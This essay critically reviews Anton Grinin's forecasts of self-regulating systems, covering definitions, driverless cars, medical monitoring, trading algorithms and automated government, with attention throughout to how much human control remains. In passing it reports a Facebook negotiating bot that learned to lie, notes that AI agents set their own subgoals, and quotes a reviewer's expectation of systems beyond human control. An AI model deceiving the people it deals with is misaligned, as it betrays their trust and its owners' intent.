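# Anton Grinin on self-regulating systems: meaning, autonomy and human control

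## What the Grinins mean by a self-regulating system

Anton Grinin is a Russian biologist and futures researcher with a PhD in biological sciences. He and Leonid Grinin, his usual co-author, forecast an age of self-regulating systems, which are technologies that run and adjust themselves with little or no human help. They expect these systems to spread through medicine, industry, daily life and government from the 2030s to the 2070s. His author page, *Grinin, Anton L.*, lists research posts at the International Center for Education and Social and Humanitarian Studies and at the Volgograd Centre for Social Research, which Leonid Grinin directs. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he wrote with Leonid and Igor Grinin, gives his affiliation as Lomonosov Moscow State University.

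Anton Grinin is the sole author of two substantial texts on self-regulating systems. One is an article, Grinin (2016), *Self-Regulation as a Global Evolutionary Mega-Trend*. The other, Grinin (2025), *Борьба за новый мировой порядок в технологическом и военно-технологическом аспектах*, opens the technology chapter of a Russian book on the struggle for a new world order. He wrote nearly everything else on the subject with Leonid Grinin, so the ideas belong to both.

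The term "self-regulating system" comes from a theory of history. *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems* (Grinin and Grinin 2016) identifies three major changes in how people produce things. The agrarian revolution brought systematic food production, and the industrial revolution brought machines driven by water and steam. The third, which the Grinins call the Cybernetic Revolution, began in the 1950s and still has decades to run. Each revolution has three phases: a burst of invention, a long period in which the inventions spread and improve, and a second burst that shows what the revolution was about. The Grinins hold that each phase has the same function in every revolution and takes up roughly the same share of its length, and they use these proportions to date a phase that has not happened yet.

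The dates given for the three phases are inconsistent. In the text of Grinin's 2025 chapter, the first phase runs from the 1950s to the 1980s, the middle phase from the 1990s to the 2030s, and the final phase from the 2030s or 2040s to the 2070s. In the chapter's diagram, the first phase lasts until the 1990s, the middle phase ends in the 2020s, and the final phase begins in the 2030s. Grinin and Grinin (2023), in *Technologies*, a chapter for a report to the Russian Association of the Club of Rome, had already described the middle phase as finished. A difference of a decade is small in a scheme that covers some twelve thousand years, but it matters more when it concerns the next decade.

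The Grinins expect seven fields to drive the final phase, with medicine probably first. The other six are additive (3D-printing), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies. The Grinins abbreviate the seven as MANBRIC.

Grinin and Grinin explain that the essence of a production revolution becomes clear only in its last phase, so they named this one after their forecast of how it will end. Because they forecast self-regulating systems, their prediction is vague if that term is vague.

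### From stars to machines

In his 2016 article, Grinin defines self-regulation very broadly, as a system's ability to stay stable and keep its basic parameters while its surroundings change. Nearly anything that lasts meets this definition, even outside technology. A star, for example, keeps its size and shape for most of its life by balancing the energy it produces against the energy it uses up, and when the hydrogen at its centre runs out, it starts to burn heavier elements.

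Grinin then sorts the cases by how they become stable. In self-organisation, order emerges from disorder, as when a gas cloud condenses into a star. In self-adjustment, a few values shift while the structure stays the same. Living things also have memory. DNA lets an organism reuse solutions that worked before, whereas the first organisms had to try out combinations. More complex systems also have control, in which one part steers the rest.

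The article is most exact when it ranks types of control. A traffic light follows a preset program. An air conditioner measures the temperature, compares it with a set value and acts on the difference. A searchlight tracking a manoeuvring aircraft has to maintain a fixed relation between quantities that are all changing. "Ultrastable" systems rank above these. When they lose their balance, they alter their own internal connections until they find a stable state. If there are too many connections to try at random, a "multistable" system sorts them into groups and searches one group at a time. Grinin's example is the regulation of body temperature in warm-blooded animals.

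Grinin puts self-control at the top. A self-controllable system can learn, make decisions independently and even modify the mechanisms it uses to deal with its surroundings. The first such system was the developed nervous system, above all the brain. Beehives, anthills and human states followed, each with a control centre and a periphery. A simple chiefdom has three levels of control (chief, heads of settlements, households), and a modern state has more than seven or eight.

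As Grinin reads it, cybernetics applied the idea of self-control only to living and social systems. He extends it to complicated "smart" technical systems because this lets him describe more existing and planned technologies in cybernetic terms. That is a reason of convenience and doesn't show that a machine and a brain do the same thing, though his later argument relies a good deal on the resemblance between them.

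The word "choice" has a similar problem. Grinin takes it from W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, for whom any determined system that moves towards balance makes a choice, because it ends up in some states and not others. In this sense, a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl makes a choice. Grinin means much more than this when he later writes of machines that choose the best course of action, and the theory does not clearly explain how the first kind of choice develops into the second.

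### The technological definitions compared

The broad definition concerns what a system keeps steady, whereas the definitions for technology concern how much people have to do. A system can meet one without meeting the other. A clockwork music box plays without help but regulates nothing, while a pilot who keeps a plane level in a storm is part of a very stable system that depends on a human.

The Grinins have defined technological self-regulating systems at least five times. One definition is in their 2024 book with Andrey Korotayev. *The Cybernetic Revolution* (Harper, 2026) reviews that book chapter by chapter.

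| Text | Human involvement | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Grinin, 2016 article | Minimal or none | Complicated learning and decision-making |
| Grinin and Grinin, 2016 book | "Minimal to zero" | Picks the best regime for given goals, or suggests alternatives |
| Grinin and Grinin, 2023 chapter | Minimal or none | Complex decisions, made independently |
| 2024 book, as Harper reports it | Less and less, in the end none | Decisions without human intervention; flexible programs |
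| Grinin, 2025 chapter | Minimal or none | Complex decisions, largely independent, by ranked parameters |

The texts are less uniform than the columns make them look. Grinin and Grinin describe the remaining human role in the most detail. Their system works most of the time without human interference. People step in when something strays unexpectedly from the set parameters, or when an important setting has to change. For some changes, the system has to signal for permission or give a human several options. A person therefore still has operating control, meaning that they steer or approve what the system does while it runs. But Grinin and Grinin also write that such systems will make "responsible decisions" in future, which suggests less human control.

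The Grinins put systems with minimal human involvement in the same class as systems with none, so a reader can't tell from the label "self-regulating" alone whether a human has a say. The difference can matter greatly to a patient or a driver, since a single human approval at the right moment may be the only thing that stops a bad decision.

Grinin's 2025 chapter has the fullest technical description. When the situation changes, the system selects the best of a number of parameters according to their hierarchy and the features of its environment. For example, a heating system may be set to put frost protection first, then comfort, then cost. In a hard frost, it will heat an empty house regardless of cost, without being told to. But someone chose that order beforehand. Grinin's definition leaves that person out, although much of the human influence on such a system comes from choosing the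 order.

In a note he adds that self-regulating systems *may* also be able to teach themselves and have flexible programs that change as the environment or the task changes. This is a weaker claim than in the 2016 article, where complicated learning was one of three marks that set self-controllable systems apart from simpler ones, along with greater efficiency and greater variability. Under the 2025 wording, a program whose rules never change can qualify as long as it needs few people and handles complex decisions.

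The same note describes how such a system is built. It has a controlling part, "a kind of brain", and peripheral parts, some of which work like sense organs while others carry out movements. Direct links and feedback links connect them. The sensors report a state, the controlling part works out a response and sends a command, the moving parts carry it out, and the sensors report the result. Grinin had set out most of this in 2016 as the general scheme of control in cybernetics, where the controlling part also has to filter out interference from the environment. This scheme fits a thermostat about as well as it fits a surgical robot, so only decision-making and the absence of human involvement can distinguish advanced systems from simple ones.

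### Borrowed ideas and a Russian word

Cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener, Ashby and Stafford Beer developed from the 1940s on, studies how complex systems receive, store and transform information to regulate themselves. The Grinins take from it the controlling part, the feedback loop and the principle that control requires processing information. They therefore treat the computers and communications of the first phase as groundwork for regulating technologies.

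The Grinins also draw on computer science. They acknowledge that they borrowed the term "self-managing systems" from its theory of control, and they cite a 2005 paper by Diao, Hellerstein, Parekh and colleagues, *Self-Managing Systems*. The aim there is to cut the cost of running computer systems by automating more of the work, ideally until no human has to intervene. The Grinins turn this engineering goal into a claim about the direction of history, and they apply it to hospitals and ministries as well as computers.

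Inconsistent English terms make this harder to follow. The Russian word is *самоуправляемые*, literally "self-managed" or "self-governed". The Grinins used it in the title of their 2015 Russian book, and their own English version of that title has "self-regulating". Later English texts use "self-managing", often joined to "self-regulating" by a slash. But Russian has a separate word for "self-regulating", and in the 2025 chapter Grinin uses the two Russian words side by side as if they differed. The English texts from 2016 also rank the terms differently. In the article, self-regulation is the broad family and self-control its highest form, while in the book "controllable" systems are the lower kind and self-regulating ones the higher. Harper makes a third distinction, in which a self-regulating system looks after a process with a particular function and a self-managing one can also manage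 itself.

Razin (Разин, 2016) reviewed the Russian book of 2015 in *Технологии XXI века. Наши надежды и опасения* and objected to the Russian term itself, not just its translation. He praised the book's division of history into periods and called its method of forecasting from repeated patterns very valuable. But he argued that its "self-managing" systems are really complex self-*regulating* systems, which differ from the rest only in having more parameters and more information. For Razin, a system that truly managed itself would make strategic decisions. When its old principles of regulation broke down, it would have to choose a new principle of organisation and set itself new goals. A machine that decided to start a war against humans would be such a system. He added that nobody needs such a machine, and that one moral limit on the Cybernetic Revolution should be to ensure that no machine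 can leave the program of self-regulation a human has set for it. He thought combat robots had already brought people close to that limit.

The Grinins' definitions support Razin, because none of them describes a system that sets its own goals. The system picks the best regime "in the context of certain goals and tasks", as Grinin and Grinin put it, or the best option under a given ranking. Programs that rewrite themselves come closer to what Razin had in mind, but in Grinin's note they change in response to tasks, and the tasks seem to come from outside. The concept therefore includes some human control, because the goals always come from somebody. No definition could settle whether that person can foresee what the system will do or stop it in time.

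### How anyone would know that the age had begun

Self-regulation in this sense comes in degrees, and the Grinins have had trouble setting the minimum. In 2016 Grinin and Grinin excluded merely "smart" things. A pillow that remembers the shape of a head, or a thermostat that memorises a person's habits, has only elements of self-regulation, because its responses stay within a narrow range fixed in advance. In a fully self-regulating system, the number of variations is "largely unlimited". They rated the car navigator highly on this test, since it can plot a route from any point to the destination. But the number of possible routes depends on the road map, so it is a poor measure of the device's independence, and the driver remains free to ignore the navigator. By 2025 Grinin had lowered the threshold, allowing that even a cash machine could count as a low-level self-regulating system.

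Self-regulating systems already exist, so their existence can't be the sign that the new age has come. Grinin agrees, writing that far from all of today's systems are 100 percent self-managing, because the human role in them is still very large. He predicts that in the final phase their number, complexity and autonomy will grow by an order of magnitude. The systems can be counted, but measuring a tenfold increase in autonomy would require a unit, and he doesn't offer one. The nearest thing to a measurement in the chapter is a chart of patents by field from 2007 to 2021, but a patent in medical technology doesn't necessarily reduce the work people do.

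His better answer is economic. Grinin writes that the final phase will have begun when an actual sector of production has formed around the new technologies. This sector can be fairly small at first, but it must grow quickly and spread its principles to other fields until a new technological order forms, which then keeps expanding for at least two decades. He thinks military industry cannot be this sector, because secrecy and high cost stop its inventions from spreading. Rockets and satellites advanced greatly from the 1950s on, but satellites took several decades to become a real part of the civilian economy. By this standard, the drones, robots and AI of the mid-2020s are forerunners of the age, and a long war or recession could delay its start.

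An observer in 2045 could roughly check this criterion by looking for a civilian sector that runs with few people and whose methods other industries are copying. But Grinin then makes his forecast somewhat harder to test. His main scenario is a breakthrough in medicine in the 2030s, but he also allows for one in robotics, driven by labour shortages, and discusses rival scenarios led by AI or by energy. He writes that wherever the breakthroughs start, they will lead one way or another to the wide use of self-regulating systems. Because his definition runs from cash machines to artificial hearts, that outcome is close to certain, and a forecast that almost any future would confirm is not very informative. The date and the leading role of medicine could more easily turn out to be wrong, so they are the parts of his forecast worth testing.

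Grinin's second argument for the date is that two theories agree on it. Many economists who work with Kondratieff waves, long upswings and downswings that last about half a century, expect a new wave to begin in the late 2020s or the 2030s. This agreement is some support, though both theories extend rhythms that scholars have found in a handful of past cases, and the Grinins have worked for years on fitting the two together.

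Harper, whose review came out in March 2026, is much warmer than Razin about the whole framework. He calls the 2024 book a "thoughtful, insightful vision" and admires the Grinins' command of detail. Leonid Grinin has co-edited the journal that published the review, *Social Evolution & History*, so this is a friendly reading. Even so, Harper notes that fully independent operation has yet to arrive, and he treats car navigation as an early example. He is also more alarmed than the Grinins. He expects the layered systems of the final phase to reach a level of organisation "beyond human control", which he finds both intriguing and frightening. Near the start of his review he describes these systems as making decisions for humanity with human input, but near the end he describes them as doing so without it.

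## Cars, ventilators and trading programs: autonomy and the role of AI

Grinin's definition doesn't settle how much a person still does, so it helps to look at the machines he applies it to. Grinin's 2025 chapter lists many that already exist. He calls the cash machine a low-level case and leaves the rest unranked, among them satellites, route-finding navigators, ventilators, artificial hearts, share-trading programs and driverless cars. Most of them get only a few words. In common designs, the machine and the people around it divide the work roughly like this:

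| System | What it senses | What it decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | Card, PIN, amount requested, notes left | Whether to pay out, after a check with the bank's computers | The customer picks the amount, the bank sets the limits |
| Satellite | Its orientation, temperature and power supply | How to turn, and what to switch off in a fault | Ground staff plan its orbit and tasks |
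| Navigator | Its position and often the traffic | Which route is fastest or shortest | The driver picks the destination and drives |
| Ventilator | Air pressure, air flow, the patient's own attempts to breathe | When and how hard to push each breath, when to sound an alarm | Clinicians choose the mode, targets and alarm limits |
| Artificial heart | In some models, blood pressure | In those models, how much blood to pump | Clinicians set a fixed rate or an allowed range |
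| Trading program | Prices and orders | What to buy or sell, how much and when | The firm picks the strategy and the loss limits |

The cash machine barely meets the definition, because applying a fixed rule to a balance is hardly a complex decision. A satellite is a better example. When something goes wrong, many satellites turn their panels to the Sun, switch off nonessential systems and wait for instructions from human operators. This fits Grinin's idea of ranked parameters well, because the satellites put survival before the mission.

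Grinin claims that ventilators and artificial hearts regulate a whole range of parameters, choose the most suitable regime and recognise situations that threaten the patient's life. For ventilators, the first claim is sound. The second overstates what many of them do, since a clinician picks the mode and the machine works within it. The third is true, and Grinin counts this ability towards the machine's independence, but a ventilator that detects a crisis mostly responds by sounding an alarm to bring a person to the bedside.

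Grinin describes trading programs, by contrast, as estimating what shares are worth, reacting to price changes, buying and selling on their own and taking the profit, thousands of times a day. If a program makes 5,000 trades in a six-and-a-half-hour session, or about 13 a minute, someone who takes five minutes to notice a fault is more than 60 trades too late. Nobody could approve each trade without defeating the purpose of the program, so people control it by setting its strategy and limits beforehand and by switching it off.

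The human role in these cases doesn't shrink steadily as the machines get more sophisticated. Clinicians closely supervise a ventilator, a complicated device with a life at stake, while a fairly simple trading program may run all morning without anyone approving anything. This difference depends more on the time available for a decision than on the machine's complexity.

### A driverless car, step by step

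A driverless car includes a navigator but also takes over the driving. The Grinins don't analyse such a car part by part, so the example below illustrates how their scheme would apply, with invented numbers and a much simplified ranking. Suppose a car is travelling along a wet street at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out and stops 20 metres ahead.

1. The peripheral parts that work like sense organs (cameras, radar and laser scanners) report a shape on the road.
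2. The controlling part, a computer, filters out interference such as reflections in puddles. It classifies the shape as a person and estimates where that person will be over the next few seconds.
3. The computer compares its options against the ranked parameters, which are to hit nobody, obey the traffic rules, arrive on time and keep the passenger comfortable, in that order. Driving on fails the first. Braking and swerving both satisfy it, but swerving would take the car into the oncoming lane and break the second. The computer therefore chooses to brake, at some cost to time and comfort.
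4. It sends a command to the brakes, which are among the parts that carry out movement. Slowing by 3 metres per second every second would stop the car in just under 17 metres.
5. Wheel sensors send back feedback. The brakes are wet, and the car is slowing by only 2 metres per second every second, at which rate it would need 25 metres to stop. After half a second it is still doing 9 metres a second with about 15 metres left. It now has to slow by about 2.7, so the computer applies more pressure, checks again and keeps correcting until the car stops.

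Nobody has operating control during these few seconds. Grinin and Grinin wrote in 2016 that a self-regulating system would have to get permission for some changes, but a car can't wait for permission to brake for a pedestrian. The human decisions came earlier, when engineers designed the car, a company chose the streets and weather it would operate in, and the passenger chose a destination.

The third step is the most idealised. Engineers can write some rules directly, but they also train a car's AI on large amounts of recorded and simulated driving. Grinin and colleagues mention Tesla's plan to spend more than a billion dollars on Dojo, a supercomputer for this kind of training. Part of the ranking then exists only in the numerical settings that the training produced. An engineer can read and edit a written ranking, but has to infer a learned one by testing how the car behaves in many situations.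 A company can therefore be responsible for a car's priorities without being able to state them exactly.

Cost can also affect the ranking. Grinin adds in a note that the best regime for an autonomous system will depend on how much energy and material it uses and on the consumer's budget. This is harmless in a heating system, but the operator of a self-driving taxi might give more weight to energy costs and less to the passenger's comfort or time, and the passenger could not easily find out.

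### AI as an engine

In their March 2024 article, Grinin and colleagues define AI as a universal technology that is "(almost) an integral part" of self-regulating systems, like the electric motor in an electric car or the combustion engine in a tractor. They expect it to become a standard block that engineers can install in primitive or very complex versions, much as people now add memory to a computer.

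A bus and a tractor can have similar engines but do quite different jobs. Similarly, AI doesn't determine the functions and operating principle of every self-regulating system. The exceptions in the article are medical, physiological, biotechnological and genetic systems, including artificial organs and genetic systems that switch some of the body's programs on or off. For instance, an implanted cell that released insulin only when blood sugar rose would regulate itself by chemistry, without AI.

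These exceptions are reasonable in principle, but most of them don't exist yet. Grinin writes that today's self-regulating systems are mostly technical or informational and that large numbers of biological and medical ones will appear in the final phase. His forecast depends on these later systems. He argues that AI can't sustain technological progress by itself and will contribute mainly as part of other systems, which is one reason he expects medicine to lead. If the biological systems arrive late, or turn out to need AI at every stage, AI will have a larger role than the comparison suggests.

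A more basic problem is where AI fits in the Grinins' scheme. An engine supplies force, so it belongs with the parts that carry out movement, while AI belongs in the controlling part. In an electric driverless car, the motor turns the wheels and the AI controls when the car slows down. A stronger motor would take the passenger to the same place, perhaps faster, but a different AI might respond differently to the same pedestrian.

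The article's list of what AI can do also fits an engine poorly. Grinin and colleagues take seven capacities from a 2013 work by Zgurovsky and Zaichenko, who used them to distinguish AI from earlier information technology:

- having a goal or a set of goals
- planning its own actions and finding solutions to problems
- learning and adapting its behaviour while it works
- working under uncertainty and with unclear instructions
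- organising and developing itself
- understanding texts in ordinary language
- generalising and abstracting from the information it has gathered

They conclude that AI "is really capable of making decisions". The list describes AI in general and isn't a test of any particular system, and many useful programs have only some of these capacities. For example, a trading program with fixed rules has a goal but may never learn, and a car can brake for a pedestrian without understanding language.

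AI agents come much closer to having all seven. An agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a task from a person and works out the steps itself. An engineer might ask one to find out why a company's website is slow. The agent reads the site's records, changes a setting, measures the speed again and tries something else if the change didn't help. This is a complete cybernetic loop, in which measurements serve as sense organs, commands to other software serve as moving parts, and the results feed back into the next attempt. It is odd to call AI the engine here, because it makes up most of the self-regulating system.

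The comparison with an engine partly holds, since developers can put the same model into many products, and an agent can act only through the computers, software and access that somebody has given it. But unlike an engine, an agent chooses intermediate goals on the way to the one it was given, so its owner can't be sure how it will do its job. This blurs the line Razin drew at systems that set their own goals, because a person sets the agent's final goal but the agent sets many of the smaller ones.

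In a note, Grinin and colleagues give the early example of a Facebook negotiating bot, trained on more than 5,800 real human dialogues, that could bargain and lie. They mention it as a warning about fraud, but it also matters for control. A company that wants a good price isn't necessarily asking the bot to lie, and has to rule out lies if it doesn't want them.

### Decisions already left to algorithms

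In their March 2024 article, Grinin and colleagues write that people already let algorithms make decisions that are "not just advisory but actually final". Their examples are trading on financial markets, collecting some legal evidence with video and infrared cameras, recognizing luggage contents and people at borders, and deciding on loans from indirect signs of creditworthiness. They say these are mainly areas where a human would have too much information and too little time, and they expect the number of such areas to grow.

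The explanation works very well for trading and less well for the others. Cameras may collect evidence that a court accepts, but the court still gives the verdict. At a border, a successful match may open a gate without an officer's involvement, while a failed match normally sends the traveller to an officer, so the algorithm's decision is final mainly for the people it lets through. Credit is the hardest example to explain by speed. A bank may have far too many applications for its staff to read closely, but most applicants could wait a day for an answer. The bank uses an algorithm largely because it costs less than a loan officer.

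Whether people were removed because of cost or speed affects how much control they could take back. An owner who automated decisions to save money chose to do without human approval and could choose differently. A bank, for example, could have an employee review every refusal if it was willing to pay for the time or if the law required it. A trading firm can't do this with each trade, nor can a carmaker with each time a driverless car brakes, because these decisions happen too fast. People have to control them through limits and testing beforehand.

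Grinin and colleagues "hope" that in most cases, now and in the future, AI will mainly help with decisions or form part of a larger decision-making complex. They write that handing decisions over to AI entirely could cause considerable problems, as they already see in the dealings between banks and their customers.

This is a hope, and it is hard to reconcile with the tenfold growth in autonomy that Grinin forecasts. If AI is part of nearly all self-regulating systems and they need hardly any people, AI will often make the decisions, because no person will be there to make them. Making AI part of a "decision-making complex" does not guarantee that a person is involved either, since every other part could also be a machine. The hope is realistic where there is time for a second opinion, as in much of medicine and lending, but much less so for self-driving cars.

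### Driverless taxis and the thirty-year forecast

In March 2024, Grinin and colleagues wrote that the development of self-driving cars had "slowed down considerably". They had some grounds for this, since California had suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Grinin and colleagues took the slowdown as support for their theory, because they expect new inventions to look less ground-breaking in the middle phase.

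In his 2025 chapter, Grinin reported that progress was already speeding up, above all in AI but also in other self-regulating systems. He took this as a sign that the final phase was close. Neither the slowdown in 2024 nor the acceleration in 2025 gives his theory much support, because the theory can accommodate both.

In the chapter, Grinin also quotes a forecast about jobs from a 2023 article he co-wrote. According to the article, robots with advanced AI threaten taxi drivers and other drivers "in principle", though in the not-too-near future, within 30 years. That means by about 2053, well into the final phase. The article also lists couriers, cleaners, nannies, cooks and waiters.

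The technology was further along than this caution suggests. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years before the forecast. The question in 2023 was therefore how quickly companies could make such services cheap and reliable enough to spread. By 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities, and Baidu was running driverless taxis in China.

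The deadline of "within 30 years" is a loose test of that. If most taxi drivers lost their work by 2035, the forecast would have met its deadline, but the remark that it was not a matter for the near future would look badly wrong. Driverless taxis can attract extra passengers while human drivers keep their jobs, so their existence doesn't settle the matter. Better evidence would be the number of people earning a living as drivers in cities where driverless taxis have run for several years.

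These services still use people. Remote staff can advise a Waymo car about a confusing scene when it requests help, but the car still does the driving. This is close to the occasional human role in Grinin and Grinin's 2016 definition. The company can do without most of the human labour because remote workers don't each have to watch one car all day, as a driver does.

### Weapons

Grinin's book discusses self-regulating weapons and drones in a later section of the same chapter. *World Order and Its Future* (Burovsky 2026), a favourable review of the book, reports Grinin's view that conflicts may soon take the form of cyberwarfare "with virtually no human involvement". That would leave much less to people than the homing missile does, which Grinin lists among existing self-regulating systems. A homing missile follows its target and corrects its own course, but a person has normally chosen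 the target and fired the missile.

In a 2024 article on technological rivalry, Grinin discusses the people who give the orders. Before drones, he writes, killing an opponent who was out of reach usually meant planting a bomb or arranging a car crash, which was complicated, expensive and dangerous for the killers. He argues that the more a technology can do, the more strongly states and other powers want to use it for their own ends. On this account, a drone that does exactly what its owner intends can still make killing more likely, because it removes much of the cost and risk that used to deter its owner.

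## Health monitoring and the digital state: systems that regulate people

The Grinins expect the final phase to begin in medicine, where their central case is a system they call a medical-biotechnological environment. Its sensors would constantly monitor a person's health, and its devices would carry out most of the treatment on their own. Unlike a driverless car, it would keep a human being within set limits. A ventilator does this too, but it regulates only breathing, and only in patients who need help with it. The environment would regulate people at home, including healthy ones, for much of their lives.

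### From a scan to an injection

The Grinins list what the environment would do but don't follow a patient through it. Suppose a 78-year-old woman with a weak heart lives alone. The system would then work roughly like this:

1. Sensors on or inside her body measure her organs and functions without a pause. She decides once, when she accepts the sensors.
2. The system compares the readings with a norm. Someone chose that norm beforehand, perhaps a doctor or a manufacturer, but the Grinins don't specify who.
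3. It advises her on her habits, such as diet and exercise. She can ignore the advice.
4. If it detects worrying signs in her mood, it connects her to a specialist, then records and analyses the conversation. The system decides to make the call and the specialist decides what to do next. The Grinins don't mention asking her first.
5. In an emergency it may give an injection or artificial respiration, tell a person or another machine to do so, or contact an emergency centre. If it gives the injection itself, nobody approves it at the time.

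The injection is fairly easy to defend, though it looks like the most alarming step. Implanted defibrillators have worked this way since the 1980s, detecting a dangerous heart rhythm and giving a shock without anyone's approval. A patient can agree to the device beforehand, since she can't consent once she has collapsed. The call about her mood is harder to justify, because she is awake and may want to be left alone.

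The Grinins also want the system to try to prevent "deviations in behavior", a much wider task than keeping a heart beating. Staying up until three in the morning is a deviation only by somebody's standard, unlike very low blood sugar, which is dangerous for anyone. Grinin and Grinin (2015), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process*, had already listed health monitoring and the "prevention of illegal actions" together as future uses. They compared the monitor to an "electronic nurse" and accepted that it would restrict people's free agency, since machines can be harder to resist than other people. They also expected small monitors to feed into large systems covering many people, in medical centres and even hotels, and warned that a "Big Brother" might take advantage of them.

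### A device that already senses and doses

In the same article, Grinin and Grinin cite a forecast of a medical device the size of a stamp. It would be placed on a wound, where it would test the blood, select medicines and inject them. They think it unlikely to appear very soon and expect such devices to handle only a narrow range of problems.

They were right about the narrow range. American regulators approved an automated insulin system for diabetes in 2016, a year after the article. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts changes in the level, and a pump adjusts the insulin dose. By the end of 2025, regulators had cleared several such systems for adults with type 2 diabetes as well as type 1. Most still need users to tell the system when they eat, because food can raise glucose faster than the injected insulin lowers it.

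The manufacturer of an insulin pump fixes a range of permitted glucose targets, the patient and clinician usually choose one within it, and the patient can return to manual dosing or take the device off. The Grinins describe no equivalent choice or exit in their environment. Insulin is also an unusually convenient case because doctors broadly agree on a safe glucose level, while they have no comparable number for a normal mood or a proper way to spend an evening. The pump is good evidence that a machine can sense and dose by itself, but much weaker evidence that one machine could sensibly manage a person's whole life.

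### Why medicine, and when

Grinin and Grinin base their case for medicine on a comparison with irrigated farming and the cotton industry, which they see as the starting points of the final phases of the agrarian and industrial revolutions. They conclude that a breakthrough sector has to sell a necessity, address a leading problem of its time and draw other technologies together. It also needs high profits, steady demand and little resistance to new methods. They argue that only medicine meets all of these conditions.

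Ageing is the main problem they have in mind. It leaves fewer workers to support more pensioners, and better health would let people work longer. In 2015 they wrote of raising the retirement age by 10 or 15 years. In his 2025 chapter, Grinin adds that a growing middle class in developing countries will spend more on health, and that pension and social funds will have to put much of their money into improving old people's lives. The demographic premise is sound. In its *World Social Report 2023*, the UN projected that the number of people aged 65 and over would more than double by mid-century.

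The claim of little resistance is much weaker, and the Grinins' own later work contradicts it. In *Does Covid-19 Accelerate the Cybernetic Revolution?*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev complain that a new drug can take 15 to 20 years to win approval, at a cost only very large companies can afford. They call this overregulation one of the most serious obstacles in the pharmaceutical industry. Strong demand doesn't guarantee an invention either. Grinin and Grinin suggested that a successful way of fighting cancer might start the breakthrough, but people have wanted one for a very long time, and the Grinins allowed that cancer might remain undefeated in the 2030s.

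The timetable has also changed. The COVID-19 article argued that the pandemic had made a start in the 2030s more certain, because it put health at the centre of politics and spending. In his 2025 chapter, Grinin again allows for a start in the 2040s. He places the first steps towards radically longer and healthier lives in that decade and expects wide use in the 2060s or 2070s. In their March 2024 article, Grinin and colleagues similarly expect the monitoring environment to be fully working in "a few decades". By then, much of the population ageing that is supposed to drive the breakthrough will have happened, and health services will have had to cope with it by other means.

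### When a choice becomes compulsory

Grinin and colleagues worry most about the monitoring of emotions. They describe research that uses radio waves, including Wi-Fi signals, to detect a person's breathing and heartbeat, from which AI infers what the person feels. A wearable device might then vibrate or squeeze the wrist as a signal to calm down. They also mention an app that checks heart rhythm for signs of burnout. They accept that such tools can help people, provided that use is voluntary and nobody passes the data on or uses it to push goods and services.

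They doubt that health monitoring will stay voluntary. In their account, a new device is at first a free choice, then "voluntary-obligatory", and finally coercive. Their example is the mobile phone, which they say a person needs even to open a bank account. A device can become coercive without any official order. Suppose a health insurer charges 1,000 euros a year and takes off 200 for customers who wear a monitor. Once nearly everyone wears one, the insurer may suspect the few who refuse of hiding an illness and charge them 2,000. Many people could then not afford to refuse, even though the monitor would still be officially optional.

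Grinin and colleagues overstate what the technology can do when they predict that it will become impossible to hide our feelings from a spy in the wireless network, because a racing heart can come from fear, joy or climbing stairs. Movement is easier to detect, and companies already sell products that do so. In 2025 Comcast, a large American internet provider, offered customers a feature that detects motion at home from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. It stays off until the customer turns it on, but guests have no control over it. Comcast's terms let it share the motion data in a police investigation.

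Grinin and colleagues end their discussion of health care by saying that this trend should restrict "human rights and freedoms as little as possible". They don't explain there how to achieve this, but refer readers to an article on global ageing. In their COVID-19 article, they call for "completely new laws" on intrusions into people's lives, which society would reach through trial and error, but they don't say what those laws would contain.

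Since February 2025 the EU has banned AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That exception could have covered the Grinins' burnout app, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines, so an employer can't use the app to monitor staff for burnout. The ban protects employees from having to accept monitoring to keep their jobs, which a consent form wouldn't do.

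### From e-government to e-state

The Grinins call the social counterpart of the monitoring environment a socio-technical self-regulating system. In the COVID-19 article, Grinin and colleagues define it as a system that carries out social and administrative functions, such as checking, rating, distributing and keeping order, with few or no officials. A simple example is a speed camera connected to an automatic fines office. The camera measures a car's speed, and a computer compares it with the limit and sends the owner a fine if the car was speeding. The system regulates the driver's behaviour, because the fine gives the driver a reason to slow down. Lawmakers or officials set the limit, and the driver can normally contest the fine.

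Grinin expects systems that regulate people to be used in airports, stations, stadiums and "smart cities", and writes that human control over them will be substantially limited and difficult. In the 2024 book, Grinin et al. describe them as able to regulate behaviour "without human participation".

The COVID-19 article treats the pandemic's electronic passes, QR codes and movement tracking as prototypes, and concludes that such systems could spread within 10 to 20 years. Some of these systems have since ended. China withdrew its national travel-tracking app in December 2022, and the EU's rules on COVID certificates expired in June 2023. A compulsory system can therefore end with the emergency, although a government that has built one can presumably build another faster.

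China's social credit system, another of the Grinins' examples, is less automatic than the idea of a social rating suggests. It relies heavily on company records and blacklists, and there is no single national score for every citizen. Courts decide who goes on the best-known blacklist, which bars people who fail to carry out court judgments from buying plane tickets. Humans are also involved in the Grinins' gentler Chinese example, in which a program looks for signs of suicide risk in posts on Weibo, a social network, and alerts volunteers, who decide how to respond.

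The Grinins derive the idea of an "e-state" from these systems. In an e-state, automated systems would replace many officials, and some levels of government, such as local authorities, could disappear because citizens would deal directly with central government. This differs from e-government, which puts existing public services online and makes them more efficient. Grinin expects the state to become cheap to run and thinks it could move from representative to direct democracy, though he notes that rapid swings in public mood might then make it unstable. He also fears total digital control over behaviour and consumption, and a "faceless and anonymous" technological power that suppresses freedom and initiative.

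Removing officials saves money, but it also removes people who might notice a mistake. One example is the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. It spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and then lost their job appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income and received benefits. The scheme then demanded money back and left them to disprove the debt. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

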